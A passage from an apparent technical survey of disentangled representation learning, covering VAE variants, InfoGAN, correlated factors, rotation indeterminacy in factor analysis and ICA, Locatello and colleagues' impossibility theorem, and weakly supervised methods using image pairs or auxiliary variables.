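A β-VAE puts more weight on all three terms. Kim and Mnih argued that the extra weight on I(x;z) damages reconstruction and may not help disentangling. Their *FactorVAE* and Chen, Li and colleagues' *β-TCVAE* therefore increase the weight on total correlation alone. The two objectives are equivalent, with β equal to 1 + γ, but the groups estimated total correlation differently. Kumar and colleagues' *DIP-VAE* penalises covariances instead.

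| Method | What it adds to the ordinary VAE penalty | How training obtains the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | (β − 1) times all three terms | a formula for each image |
| β-TCVAE | (β − 1) times total correlation | a weighted estimate from a batch |
| FactorVAE | γ times total correlation | a discriminator |
| DIP-VAE | squared covariances between dimensions, and the squared gap between each variance and 1 | the covariances in a batch |

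Total correlation is hard to compute because q(z) is an average over every image in the collection. β-TCVAE estimates total correlation from a small batch. Each batch includes the image that produced the code being evaluated, which would distort a plain average, so the method reweights the terms. The estimate is still biased, but the method needs no extra network.

FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each dimension separately, so a new code might combine the first number from one image with the second number from another. This removes any dependence between dimensions. A discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. It outputs D(z), the probability that a code z is real, and the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real codes approximates the total correlation. Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation, but the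 true value still fell during training.

DIP-VAE is simpler to train, but its covariance penalty misses non-linear dependence, as Cheung and colleagues' penalty did. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty only to the encoder's means, while DIP-VAE-II applies it to the sampled codes, which include noise. DIP-VAE-I keeps every dimension active, so it may spread one factor over several dimensions if the code has more dimensions than the data have factors.

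Kim and Mnih point out that a code carrying no information about the images also has zero total correlation. A low value is therefore informative only if the model still reconstructs its images, and a fair comparison has to hold reconstruction error constant.

### The scores of 2017 and 2018

To score a model, Higgins and colleagues fixed one factor, varied the others, and tested whether a linear classifier could identify the fixed factor from the codes. On the shape images, a β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, a plain VAE 61.58%, and a method that used some labels 99.3%. The β-VAE used two dimensions for rotation, apparently its sine and cosine. Kim and Mnih exposed a flaw in the score when they found a β-VAE that scored 100% without encoding rotation at all.

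Kim and Mnih used a different score and compared the methods at the same reconstruction error. Averaged over ten runs, FactorVAE reached about 0.82 and β-VAE about 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Both found position and size but had trouble with rotation, and neither reliably captured shape (heart, square or ellipse). On Shapes3D, the best runs of both methods scored 1.00, but across many runs both struggled to separate shape from size.

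Kumar and colleagues directly measured how much reconstruction quality fell. Their separation score compares how well the best and second-best dimensions predict each factor, and a higher score is better.

| Model on the shape images | Separation score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
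| DIP-VAE-II, heavy penalty | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-II separated the factors almost as well as the strongest β-VAE and had about 30% less error, but its error was still more than four times that of a plain VAE. DIP-VAE-I barely increased the error but separated the factors much less. Kumar and colleagues also applied their own version of Higgins and colleagues' score and got 80.7% for β = 4, far below the original 99.23%. Apparently, the same method on the same images could give very different results when different researchers tested it.

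Chen, Li and colleagues provided the most direct evidence linking total correlation to disentanglement. Across 40 random starts per setting, β-TCVAE models with lower average total correlation had markedly higher average disentanglement scores. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference. Scores varied widely between runs, however. About half of the β-TCVAE runs scored well, but the others could still do poorly.

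### InfoGAN

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) started from the generator instead of an encoder. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn random noise into images that a discriminator classifies as real. The generator can use the noise in any way that produces convincing images, so the individual numbers in the noise may not have clear effects on the image.

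InfoGAN splits the input into ordinary noise and a short code c, whose parts are drawn independently. An extra network Q looks at each generated image and tries to recover c. Training rewards the generator when Q succeeds, by adding λ times

E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c)

to the generator's objective, where H(c) is the entropy of the code. This quantity is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the image. A β-VAE charges for information between image and code, whereas InfoGAN pays for it. The reward prevents the generator from ignoring c, but it doesn't require each part of c to control one factor. A generator that mixed two parts reversibly could earn the same reward.

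For handwritten digits, Chen, Duan and colleagues used one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. The ten-way code came to represent the digit. When they matched each value to a digit, it classified images with 5% error, although training had used no labels. The continuous codes controlled slant and width. Choosing ten values did rely on knowing that there are ten digits, and Higgins and colleagues criticised the method for depending on such prior knowledge. In their tests on the shape images, InfoGAN scored 73.5%. Kim and Mnih tried a version that trained more stably, but it learned only size. They suspected that part of the reason was the design of its networks, which they had not tuned extensively.

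*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) combines InfoGAN's reward with FactorVAE's penalty. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies the same penalty to codes made of discrete symbols.

### Latent traversals

Nobody had recorded the true factors of most face and chair pictures, so the evidence from them consisted of *latent traversals*. To make one, a researcher changes one dimension of a code in small steps, holds the others fixed and decodes each version. The resulting row of pictures might show a chair gradually turning.

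These rows were persuasive because anyone could see what a dimension did, and because some of the factors had never been labelled. InfoGAN produced faces that went smoothly from wide to narrow. A single β-VAE had separate dimensions for a chair's viewing angle, width and leg style, while a plain VAE mixed width with leg style. The β-VAE also generated an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from its training data. Chen, Li and colleagues found 15 attributes in celebrity photographs and could push a dimension far enough to produce complete baldness.

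But a traversal shows only how changing one dimension affects one starting image in one trained model. Another dimension may also rotate the chair, or the same dimension may affect a different chair differently. Kim and Mnih concluded that a reliable comparison would require inspecting many traversals across starting images, runs and stages of training, which would take too long and still be subjective. Locatello and colleagues later trained more than 12,000 models to compare the methods systematically.

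Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing β by looking at the traversals when no labels were available, so a good-looking traversal from a model chosen this way is weak evidence that the method usually works. They did find that β values chosen by eye on the shape images closely matched those chosen by score, but that check requires known factors. Traversals can also hide the fact that one dimension controls two attributes. Chen, Li and colleagues showed some dimensions in one direction only, because an attribute appeared only on that side. In their fuller list, they describe moustaches as shared with glasses and smiles as shared with shadow, so these dimensions apparently controlled two attributes each.

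### When the factors are correlated

All these methods assume that the true factors are independent. Ridgeway had already pointed out that facial hair and gender are not, so a code that treats them as independent will generate bearded women as often as bearded men. That is a fault if the aim is to generate typical faces. But separating correlated factors can help security software, which should not accept an impostor who wears the user's style of glasses.

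Correlation between factors also changes which code the penalty favours. In the altered shape collection, every heart is on the left and every square is on the right, so shape and column share one bit. A disentangled code stores that bit twice, so its total correlation is 1 bit. Another code uses one number for the half the shape is in and a second for its position within that half. This code takes 1 + 4 = 5 bits and has zero total correlation, so the penalty favours it. But it is entangled, because changing the first number turns a heart into a square and also moves it 16 columns to the right.

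Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version for models whose prior has independent dimensions, such as the plain VAE. If the true factors are dependent and a smooth, reversible map can turn their distribution into the prior, a model can match the data perfectly only with an entangled code, because a disentangled model would generate rare combinations of factors too often.

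To test how much this matters in practice, they trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. The unsupervised models used six methods, including all the VAE variants above. In each training set, one pair of factors was correlated, such as object size and orientation in Shapes3D. They then scored how hard it was to separate two factors in the code, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

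| Correlation in Shapes3D | Size and orientation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

When the correlation was strong, one dimension typically followed size and orientation rising together, and another followed departures from that pattern. The effect was smaller on the other datasets. For rotation and horizontal position in dSprites, the score rose only from 0.11 to 0.17. Chen, Li and colleagues had earlier reported that β-TCVAE handled dependent factors, but they tested only two pose factors with a mild bias, in which the most common combination was four times as likely as the rarest. Even with this bias, disentangled results became less likely.

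The entangled models had still learned a good deal about the two factors. The Shapes3D model that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely could reconstruct combinations of size and orientation that never occurred in training. It had the information but stored it along the wrong axes, which may be why a small correction worked. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression on the two mixed dimensions reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. This correction failed for some unordered factors, such as colour, and when more than two dimensions were mixed. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better and often gave perfect disentanglement.

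### Asking for less than independence

Labels alone don't solve the problem if training still requires independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that when attributes are correlated, no code can both describe them fully and keep their blocks independent. It proposes *conditional* independence, which requires the blocks to be independent only once the relevant attribute is known. In the collection of hearts and squares, the shape block is constant among hearts, so it can't predict the column there, and the disentangled code meets this requirement. But this method needs labels for the attributes.

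*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) proposes a remedy that doesn't use labels. The method assumes only that every combination of factor values is possible, however rare. Cows usually stand on grass, for instance, but one could stand on sand. For each pair of dimensions, the method forms every combination of the values in a batch, finds the combination farthest from its nearest actual code, and penalises that distance. Applied to positions on a square grid, this penalty also favours encoding the column and row over encoding their sum and difference, because every column can occur with every row, but the largest possible sum occurs only with a difference of zero.

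They tested the penalty alone and combined with earlier methods. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure the degree to which each dimension encodes only one factor. In the correlated collections, one factor was correlated with all the others.

| Training images | β-VAE | β-VAE with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, independent | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| Shapes3D, correlated | 38.0 | 63.5 |
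| dSprites, independent | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| dSprites, correlated | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Robot arm, independent | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| Robot arm, correlated | 11.8 | 16.1 |

The new penalty improved every score, including those for independent factors, where the original assumption was correct. On the robot-arm images of Gondal and colleagues, the best setting of β was zero, so the old penalty didn't help. Correlation still lowered the scores sharply, and on dSprites even the improved model separated the factors only slightly. The weaker assumption can also fail. If hearts never appear on the right, some combinations of shape and column are missing, and the new penalty again works against the disentangled code.

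## Why the data alone do not determine the factors

Correlation between factors is only part of the difficulty. Even if the factors are independent and a model reproduces every image perfectly, other codes that mix the factors fit the images just as well. Sceptics conclude that no amount of unlabelled data can determine which code is right. Psychologists had much the same argument about exam results decades before researchers trained networks on images.

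### Rotated factors in psychology

In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a form of *factor analysis*, which explains many test scores with a few hidden abilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus some noise, and psychologists call the weights *loadings*. Suppose students take four tests. Either pair of abilities in this table could explain their results.

| Test | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability | Overall ability | Leaning towards mathematics |
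|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Comprehension | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

If the two abilities in a pair are uncorrelated, and the abilities and test scores all have variance 1, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. For vocabulary and comprehension, the first pair gives 0.64 + 0 and the second gives 0.32 + 0.32, so both total 0.64. For vocabulary and algebra, both pairs give zero. The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees, and rotating by any other angle would give the same correlations. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the factors follow bell curves, every rotation fits the data equally well (recounted in Rohe and Zeng, 2020, *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*).

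Thurstone chose among the rotations by preferring *simple structure*, which means loadings with as many zeros as possible. For instance, every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and few tests should depend on both factors of any pair. To his surprise, the idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". He rotated by hand, plotting pairs of factors and looking for two streaks of points to line up with the axes. In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned the preference into a calculation called *Varimax*, which finds the rotation that makes the squared loadings in each column vary as much as possible. In the example, the squares in each of the first two columns are 0.64 and 0, with a variance of about 0.1. Every square in the last two columns is 0.32, so the variance is zero. Varimax therefore gives the first two columns, which represent separate verbal and mathematical abilities.

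But students might really differ in an overall ability and a leaning towards mathematics, and the correlations would be the same. Rohe and Zeng argue that simple structure is more than a matter of taste. According to a theorem of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, the joint distribution of independent factors looks the same from every angle only if the factors follow bell curves. With any other distribution, the data contain information about the right rotation, although the correlations don't. Varimax can find that rotation if the independent factors have heavier tails than a bell curve, with most values near zero and a few large ones. A factor that is exactly zero in more than five-sixths of cases, but not in all of them, always has such tails. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was in effect testing whether the rotation could be recovered.

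Rohe and Zeng illustrated this with the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Their plots showed Thurstone's streaks, and Varimax lined them up with the axes. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) makes the same assumption about tails and proves guarantees for a variant of the method. Thurstone advised caution where the assumption fails. He drew points spread evenly inside a circle and remarked that no choice of axes would convince anyone.

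Even when the rotation is fixed and the loadings are known, the values of the factors remain undetermined, as Elffers, Bethlehem and Gill (1978) point out in *Indeterminacy problems and the interpretation of factor analysis results*. They think a strong theory of the subject can partly determine the loadings, but they regard the indeterminacy of the factors as a major obstacle to interpretation.

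### Undoing a linear mixture

*Independent component analysis*, or ICA, makes the assumption about distributions explicit. In its model, x = As, the observed numbers x are weighted sums of independent sources s, and A is an unknown, invertible table of weights. There are as many observed numbers as sources, and there is no noise. If at most one source follows a bell curve, independence determines the sources up to order, sign and scale. Pierre Comon's 1994 paper made this result well known, though Darmois and Skitovich had proved it in the 1950s.

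*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* gives a short proof for sources with smooth distributions. With two sources it goes like this:

1. Rescale the observations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The only remaining uncertainty is a rotation by some angle θ.
2. Suppose that the rotated numbers x₁ and x₂ are independent too. The logarithm of their joint density is then a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero.
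3. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the two sources' densities. The mixed derivative works out as sin θ cos θ [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)], and this must be zero for all values of s₁ and s₂.
4. Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs, or both second derivatives equal the same constant. In the second case both log-densities are quadratic, which makes both sources bell curves.

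For example, if we treat a shape's column and row as continuous and evenly spread, they fill a square when plotted against each other. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because they fill a diamond. A learner given the diamond can rotate it until its sides line up with the axes.

One way to find the angle is to use *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of a quantity scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and an even spread has 1.8. The sum of two evenly spread quantities has 2.4, closer to the bell curve, as the central limit theorem suggests. ICA can therefore find the column and the row by searching for the directions in which the data look least like a bell curve.

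Varimax would get this case wrong. It maximizes fourth powers, so if we apply it to the positions themselves, it would select the angle that gives 2.4 over the one that gives 1.8 and return the sum and difference. That is the worst possible angle for evenly spread positions, although the same rule works for newspaper articles, where most words are absent.

### Curved mixtures

Photographs aren't weighted sums of their factors. If the generator can be any smooth, invertible function, independence no longer determines the sources, whatever their distributions. In 1952, Darmois gave a construction that shows this.

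If we replace each person's weight in a large population with its rank among people of exactly the same height, from 0 for the lightest to 1 for the heaviest, the ranks are spread evenly at every height. Height and rank are therefore independent, and together they determine weight, so they meet every requirement for a pair of independent sources. But we could also have kept weight and ranked people by height among those of equal weight, or started with some blend of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent sources. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since any observed variable could count as a source. Knowing the distributions of the true sources wouldn't help, because we can stretch each new source to match any distribution we like.

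Achille and Soatto built their single nuisance in the same way, by ranking the images within each class.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999, and researchers usually cite their paper for the result. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure. The result still stands, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) starts from it, noting that extra observed variables can restore uniqueness. Restricting the generator can also help. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose a restriction based on how each source influences the mixture.

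### The impossibility theorem

The best-known version in the disentanglement literature is the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Suppose there are at least two factors, z₁ to z_d, which are continuous and independent. Then there are infinitely many reversible functions f with two properties:

- The mixed factors f(z) have exactly the same joint distribution as the original factors z.
- Almost everywhere, changing any one of the original factors changes every one of the mixed factors.

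The simplest case is the earlier one of a column a and a row b that each follow a bell curve, here with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (a − b)/√2, v = (a + b)/√2

The joint density of a and b is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2), so it depends only on the distance of the point (a, b) from the origin. Rotation preserves this distance, so u² + v² = a² + b². The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (a, b), and u and v are also independent.

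Now let g(a, b) be the generator that draws the shape. Define another generator that undoes the rotation and then draws:

g*(u, v) = g((v + u)/√2, (v − u)/√2)

A shape at a = 1, b = 0 has u = v = 0.71, and g* converts these back to 1 and 0 before drawing the same picture. If one machine picks a and b at random and uses g, while another picks u and v at random and uses g*, they produce the same images with the same frequencies. Yet the factors are column and row for the first machine and positions along the two diagonals for the second.

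Rotating evenly spread factors produces a diamond-shaped distribution, which reveals the rotation. The theorem avoids this by converting each factor to a bell-curve distribution, rotating the converted factors, and then converting them back to an even spread. Suppose the column and row are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a shape is at column 0.84, row 0.50.

1. Replace each number with the point on a bell curve that has the same share of the curve below it. Since 84% of a bell curve lies below 1 and half lies below 0, this gives (1, 0).
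2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.71, 0.71).
3. Replace each number with the share of the bell curve below it, which gives (0.76, 0.76).

If the shape moves to column 0.50 and stays in the same row, both numbers in the code change, to (0.50, 0.50). But the codes still fill the square evenly, so the two numbers are independent. The penalty on total correlation therefore can't detect this mixture, although it did favour column and row over their plain sum and difference.

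The general proof works the same way. It uses each factor's cumulative distribution function to convert the factor to a uniform distribution, then converts that to a normal distribution. It rotates or reflects the resulting variables with a matrix that has no zero entries, then reverses the two conversions. Infinitely many matrices meet this condition, so there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors.

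The theorem covers only continuous factors, and the positions in dSprites are discrete, but discrete factors have the same problem. If we number the columns and rows from 0 to 31, we can encode column c and row r as c + r and c + 2r, starting again from 0 after 31. Column 10, row 4 becomes (14, 18). Moving one column to the right gives (15, 19), and moving to the next row instead gives (15, 20). Every pair of numbers occurs exactly once, so the two numbers are independent, though each depends on both column and row.

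### What the theorem excludes

Suppose a method recovers column and row perfectly from images that g produced. If g* had produced the same images, the method would return the same code, but that code would mix the factors of g*. The method can't be right in both cases, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), stresses that this holds even with unlimited data. By contrast, some supervised methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, would reach the right answer with enough data.

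The theorem therefore rules out a method that is guaranteed to recover independent factors from images alone, whatever the generator. It leaves open whether a method can succeed for the generators that occur in practice. The mixed generator g* has to contain an extra step that undoes the mixing. For column and row that step is trivial, and diagonals are a reasonable way to describe position. Mixing shape and colour would be much stranger, since each "factor" would have to change both at once in exact coordination. A learner that favours simple decoders might therefore find the familiar factors, if the real generator is simplest when described by those factors.

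Locatello and colleagues make the same allowance, concluding that unsupervised learning needs an *inductive bias*, an assumption that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. The bias has to be in the model, so that training settles on a particular solution, and it has to match the data, so that this solution is the true one. Varimax has a bias that selects a particular solution, but whether that bias matches depends on the data. A preference for smooth codes would rule out the code that starts again after 31, but not the rotation through bell curves, which is smooth.

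How much the theorem added is debatable. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that it may not surprise anyone who knows the ICA literature, and they present the explicit construction of completely entangled factors as the main novelty. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* describes that construction as a slight variation on Darmois's. It also points out that VAEs usually assume normally distributed factors, which brings back the old rotation problem. Researchers who trained VAEs had nevertheless reported well-separated factors, so some bias must have been at work, though the theorem does not establish how reliable it was.

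### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which lets the code carry more information as training proceeds. They trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. They did this on seven image collections: dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D, and three harder versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. This produced 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, all with the same network design and a ten-dimensional code. They then graded the models with six scores, each comparing the code with the true factors in a different way.

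The penalties made the sampled codes less correlated. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the code, without the sampling noise, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means. The sampled codes can be less correlated than the means because noise can hide dependence between the means.

Averaged over scores and collections, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. These figures are averages, and for one score, method alone explained 1% of the variance on Cars3D but 89% on the *Scream* images. All six methods are VAEs with an added constraint on the code, so we can't infer much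 from the 37% about how a different kind of method would have done.

Because runs vary so much, a user needs a way to choose a good one. Quantities computed without labels, such as reconstruction error and estimated total correlation, showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. One would expect this if entangled and disentangled codes can fit the data equally well, although the experiment doesn't prove that this was the reason.

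The researchers also tested whether good settings carry over. They picked the method and strength that did best on one collection, using one score and one seed, then trained a model with those settings and a different seed and compared it with a model chosen at random. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen settings matched or beat the random choice, which a useless rule would do about half the time. It includes the figures from a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), which added the robot-arm photographs and a seventh score, for over 14,000 models in all.

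| What changed, besides the seed | 2019 study | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| The score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| The image collection | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Both | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The 80.7% is of little use to someone without labels, because computing the score requires the true factors. In the realistic case of a new, unlabelled dataset, the advantage over chance was small. Even a good setting didn't help with choosing among its 50 random seeds. Settings did carry over well between dSprites and its coloured version, but the images in the two datasets are nearly the same.

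Finally, the researchers tested the common claim that a disentangled code lets a system learn new tasks from fewer examples. The tasks were to predict each true factor from the code. They divided a predictor's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000, so a ratio near 1 means that 100 examples were nearly enough. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios, although on Shapes3D two of the scores did go with higher ratios for one type of predictor. The ratio can also mislead, because a code that holds little information can have a high ratio if the predictor is almost as inaccurate after 10,000 examples as after 100. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios for this reason on the *Scream* images.

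On dSprites, and to some degree on Shapes3D, higher disentanglement was associated with higher accuracy overall. Locatello and colleagues couldn't tell whether disentanglement was the cause, since some of the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains. They also warn against reading too much into the negative result on efficiency, because few of their models were reliably disentangled and models trained with labels might behave differently.

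The study's design also limits its conclusions. It used simplified image collections, kept the network, code size and optimiser fixed, and tried only six strengths per method, chosen in advance. For a fair comparison, every method used batches of 64 images, although the original work had used 400 for DIP-VAE and 2,048 for β-TCVAE. Some methods might have done better with their own settings. The results cover a family of VAEs from 2017 and 2018 and can't show that all later unsupervised methods are equally unreliable.

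### Choosing a model without labels since 2019

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) soon responded to the negative result on choosing models. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, they train many models and compare their codes in pairs. Two models that have both found the true factors should agree, apart from the order and sign of their dimensions, while entangled models are more likely to mix the factors in different ways. The method therefore gives higher scores to models that resemble many others. Across 5,400 models of six kinds, it performed about as well as existing methods that use labels.

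This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method depends on a bias in VAE training that makes different runs tend to learn the same factors. Duan and colleagues draw on theoretical work about why VAEs have this bias. Agreement between runs is evidence that they share a bias, but not that the bias is right. Träuble and colleagues' models typically mixed size and orientation in the same way when the two were strongly correlated, so a method that rewards agreement would probably have favoured the entangled code.

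Locatello and colleagues mention the method as a possible way to find stable settings, but still call the problem of choosing models without labels unsolved. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also describes the problem as open and proposes another label-free ranking of VAEs. This ranking correlates well with the models' performance on later tasks, which is useful if those tasks are the goal, but an entangled code can also perform well on them.

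*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) reports that a very small number of labelled images is enough to pick good models from a set trained without labels, even if the labels are imprecise or cover only some of the factors. Using the labels during training worked better. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, the test involved 23,040 models in groups of 36, and 100 labels amount to about 0.01% of dSprites or 0.5% of Cars3D. Picking one model out of 36 takes only about five bits of information, which may be why so few labels suffice. But whoever provides the labels has to know what the factors are, and Locatello and colleagues had warned that this may be hard for data that people can't interpret as easily as images.

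## Recovering factors from pairs, actions and interventions

Besides labels, a learner can use information about how images change. Turning a mug in front of a camera produces pictures in which the viewpoint changes and the mug does not, without anyone having to record the angle. The impossibility theorem concerns individual images in no particular order, with no additional information. Many researchers accept the theorem and conclude that the learner should also see how the data change, because two sets of factors that predict the same individual images can predict different changes.

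### One pair worked by hand

Suppose pictures of a mug vary only in viewpoint a and brightness b, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Rotating these factors by 45 degrees gives the code u = (a − b)/√2, v = (a + b)/√2, which fits single images just as well. Two pictures of the mug taken under the same light from different viewpoints have the same b but different values of a.

| Code | First picture | Second picture | Numbers that change |
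|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint and brightness | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | one |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41) | both |

If training uses the fact that the two pictures share one of their two factors, one number in the code must be the same for both. The rotated code breaks this rule, as does every other rotation except a multiple of 90 degrees.

If the diagonals u and v were the true factors, the pairs would look different. A pair that shared u might go from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the viewpoint and the light would change together. We can therefore use pairs to tell apart two sets of factors that produce the same single images with the same frequencies.

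Pairs that differ only in viewpoint still don't fully separate viewpoint from brightness. The number that stays constant within each pair must depend only on brightness, but the other may mix the two factors, as in the code (a + b, b), where a is viewpoint and b is brightness. Szabó and colleagues' reference ambiguity arises in a similar way. In this example, adding pairs that differ only in brightness prevents the mixing, because one number must stay constant within those pairs, and both numbers in (a + b, b) change when b does.

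### Batches in which one thing varies

Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, built this rule into training. Their network turned a picture of a face into 200 numbers. They wanted one number for the face's left–right angle, one for its up–down angle and one for the direction of the light, with the other 197 describing the face itself. They rendered faces from a 3D model in batches of 20, and within each batch only one of these four things varied. For a batch in which only the left–right angle varied, training worked like this:

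1. The encoder turns all 20 pictures into codes.
2. The method replaces every number except the one for the left–right angle with its average over the batch, so the 20 codes now differ in one number only.
3. The decoder redraws the 20 pictures from these codes. Training adjusts the decoder and the angle number to reduce the error, so that number has to account for every difference between the pictures.
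4. A weak signal pushes the other 199 numbers towards their batch averages, which teaches the encoder to keep them constant when a face turns.

The trained network could redraw a new face from other angles and under different lighting. The number it used to encode the left–right angle followed the true angle, but with a jump where the face looks straight ahead. The training data did not include the angles, but someone had to know which factor varied in each batch and reserve a place for it in the code.

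According to *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), full disentanglement is possible if the learner has any one of three kinds of pairs for every factor: pairs known to share that factor, pairs known to differ in it, or pairs ranked by it.

### Pairs that differ in unknown ways

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that factors can be identifiable from pairs of images even when nobody has recorded which factors changed. An example is two nearby frames from a robot's camera, where some joints have moved and others haven't. The theorem assumes continuous, independent factors and a smooth, reversible generator. In the second image of each pair, k factors take new values drawn at random and the rest stay the same. The learner is given k but not which factors changed. With unlimited pairs, any model that meets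 these conditions and reproduces the pairs recovers each factor separately, up to order and rescaling.

The most important further condition is that, for every factor, there are two kinds of pair whose shared factors overlap only in that factor. Suppose the factors are column, row and size. In pairs that share column and row, two numbers in the code stay constant, so those numbers can depend only on column and row. In pairs that share column and size, the constant numbers can depend only on column and size. A number that stays constant in both kinds of pair can therefore depend only on column. If column and row always changed together, comparing pairs in this way could not separate them.

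In practice k is unknown and may differ from pair to pair, so the method estimates it. For each dimension of a VAE's code, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two images' bell curves. It then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence. If a three-number code has divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1, so the first two dimensions fall below it and count as shared.

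In each shared dimension, the method then replaces both images' curves with a single curve that has their average mean and average variance. It leaves the third dimension alone and decodes both images. The shared dimensions are now identical for both images, so the third must encode every difference between them. If the code is already disentangled and at least one factor stayed the same, the threshold picks the right dimensions. Early in training the code is not disentangled, and there is no proof that the threshold picks correctly then.

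Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and the robot-arm photographs, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The models that estimated which factors each pair shared separated the factors better than the unsupervised ones. They remained competitive even when the researchers used labels to pick the best unsupervised models. The plain VAE weight of β = 1 usually did best, so the pairs apparently encouraged the separation that a heavy penalty was supposed to produce. Reconstruction error, which requires no labels, was also a good guide for choosing among models trained on pairs, though not among those trained on single images.

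The method worked best when few factors changed. On the robot-arm photographs, telling a model which factor had changed generally helped if no other factor had changed. If others had changed too, identifying only one made the results worse, because the model treated the others as shared.

### Time or class as extra information

Pairs are unnecessary if each image comes with some other observation, such as the time of recording or a class label. Suppose a camera watches a moving shape on two days. On Monday its column has variance 1 and its row has variance 4, and on Tuesday the variances are swapped. Within each day, column and row are independent and normally distributed. After a 45-degree rotation, the two new coordinates have a correlation of −0.6 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday. A learner that is given the day and looks for factors that are independent within each day can reject the rotated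 code.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* extends this to nonlinear generators with the *identifiable VAE*, or iVAE. The iVAE learns a different prior for each value of the extra variable instead of using one fixed prior. The theorem behind it assumes that the factors are independent once that variable is known, though they need not be independent overall. It also assumes that each factor follows a distribution from a broad standard family and that different settings of the factors give different images before noise is added.

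The theorem also requires the extra variable to take nk + 1 values with sufficiently different effects, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of adjustable quantities that govern each factor's distribution. With two factors whose means and variances both change, data from five days are needed. In most cases, the iVAE then recovers each factor up to order and rescaling. An important exception is when the factors follow bell curves and only their means change. If the shape's average position moved from day to day while column and row kept the same spread, the rotated numbers would be independent on every day, and the old ambiguity would return.

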